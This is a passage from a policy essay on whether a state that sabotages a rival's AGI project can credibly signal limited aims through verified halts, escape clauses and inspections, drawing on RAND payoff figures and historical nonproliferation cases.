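The most serious objection to reciprocal self-restraint is that it seems useful only when A and B could have agreed on limits without any attack. B has no reason to believe in A's restraint after an attack unless the two can verify each other's limits, and that same verification would have made an agreement possible beforehand.

One reply is that B may refuse a limit even if both sides could fully verify it. Under the RAND payoffs with *c* at 10, if B is ahead and has a 70% chance of being first if both countries accelerate, racing is worth 66 to B. A verified limit that gave both an even chance would be worth only 60, so B turns it down. If A then sabotages B's project and the odds become even, racing is worth 50 to each, and both prefer the limit.

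So coercion can make a state willing to negotiate. But if A's attack is so successful that A gets the 70% chance, A prefers racing, worth 66, to a limit, worth 60. With these payoffs, both states want the agreement only while A's chance of being first is between 37.5% and 62.5%. A leading state that attacks the runner-up moves the odds out of that range, or further out of it. The reply therefore works best for an attacker that was behind. A leader could use it only if it had bound itself to the limit before attacking, while others could still make it regret backing out.

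The historical cases give some support to the idea that pressure can produce talks. Libya, Iran and Syria all made concessions under pressure or threat, whereas Iraq after 1981 and Iran after 2025 responded to strikes by hiding more from inspectors. The cases are few, and governments probably resort to bombing when a dispute is already harder to settle. Still, the cases suggest that A is more likely to get B to negotiate by threatening it than by attacking it.

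A second reply is that verification can reveal a violation but can't end it, so states that share a limit may still need force if one of them cheats. MIRI's draft agreement allows force in this way, after its members have accepted the same rule. Force need not be the first remedy. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe propose an "AI cartel" of leading states and companies to enforce standards that make military AI recognisable. Firms would have a reason to comply, since those outside could lose access to lucrative markets. But exclusion would not stop a government that thought it was close to superintelligence and was willing to give up the trade.

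The objection also assumes that A and B can check on each other equally easily. A may have attacked because it could not tell what was happening inside B's laboratory, but it may still be able to restrain itself visibly, by turning off a cluster that satellites already watch. The objection is much stronger if A offers to give up fully automated research, which B could confirm only from inside A's laboratories.

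It remains a good argument against attacking a state that would have accepted a verified limit, and it gives B and other governments a reason to check whether A offered one before attacking. If A sought dominance, it would hesitate to make a serious offer, because B might accept. If A had published terms it was ready to start on and B had refused them, that would be better evidence of A's limited aims than most promises A could make after the attack. Making the offer also would not slow A's progress unless B accepted.

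### What A risks by holding back

Suppose a third state, C, is 9 months behind A. If A halts for 12 months and C keeps working, C will end up 3 months ahead. A could insist on an escape clause that lets it resume when C comes within 3 months. A would then halt for 6 months and work for the other 6, and its lead over B would grow to 12 months. B would have to decide whether that was still acceptable, and whether A was exaggerating C's progress.

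Being overtaken may matter less than A fears. Abraham and colleagues point out that their model leaves out the benefits a second-place country may get from the leader's efforts. Mueller thinks China might choose to be a "fast follower" for this reason, letting the Americans reach AGI first and then putting it to better use. According to other work from RAND, if damaging AI incidents become common, skill in managing them could itself be a source of national advantage. These arguments are plausible for ordinary economic competition, but A cannot rely on them if the first state to automate its research can shut the others out.

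A's restraint can also influence how many others race. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing might be justified against an opponent that was certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and that a state can affect its opponent's choice. This is a fair point about B, which may slow down if A does, but it is less persuasive about C, which nobody attacked and may see the quarrel as an opportunity.

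B might also rebuild in secret. If everyone believes that B lost 12 months but it recovers after 6, a 12-month halt by A wipes out A's whole lead. An attacked state has good reason to hide its next project, as Iraq did. A could reduce the danger by halting for three months at a time and renewing the halt only if B let inspectors confirm the state of its repairs. Neutral inspectors would be almost essential, because otherwise B would have to open its sites to the country that bombed one of them. Short halts are also weaker evidence of A's motives, because a state seeking dominance would risk only three months on each.

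B, or A's own public, may still mistake A's restraint for weakness. Timing probably matters, because a halt announced before a successful attack looks like part of a plan, while one that follows a failed attack looks like fear of retaliation. A could show that it can still strike, but this would revive B's fear of a second attack.

A's leaders could face considerable pressure at home against restraint. In *Infinite Potential*, Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025) reported on exercises in which participants advised the US government on how to respond to a rival's AGI project. Those who thought AGI would give the first country to develop it an advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing the government's usual procedures. A's leaders would have attacked B partly because they shared that belief, and they would then have to persuade the same officials to restrain A's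 own AI development.

### An attacker that is far behind

Self-restraint is neither necessary nor useful for an attacker with no frontier AI, such as Ukraine or Iran, because it would address a fear that the target does not have. The target will judge the attacker's aims by what the attacker hit, what it demanded and whether it stopped.

The target may instead suspect that the attacker was acting for someone else. If a small country sabotaged a Chinese laboratory and an American company gained a year, Beijing would look at what the American company did with that year. Only the United States, not the small country, could offer assurance about that.

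The case is different if the attacker is behind but still in the race. Suppose A trails B by 12 months and then sets B back by 18. If A keeps working at full speed, it ends up 6 months ahead, even though it claimed to be restoring a balance. A could promise not to train anything more capable than the best model B had before the attack. This promise wouldn't slow A down for the first 12 months, so B would learn little from it at first. It would begin to restrict A in the thirteenth month, when A had matched B's old model and would have to stop.
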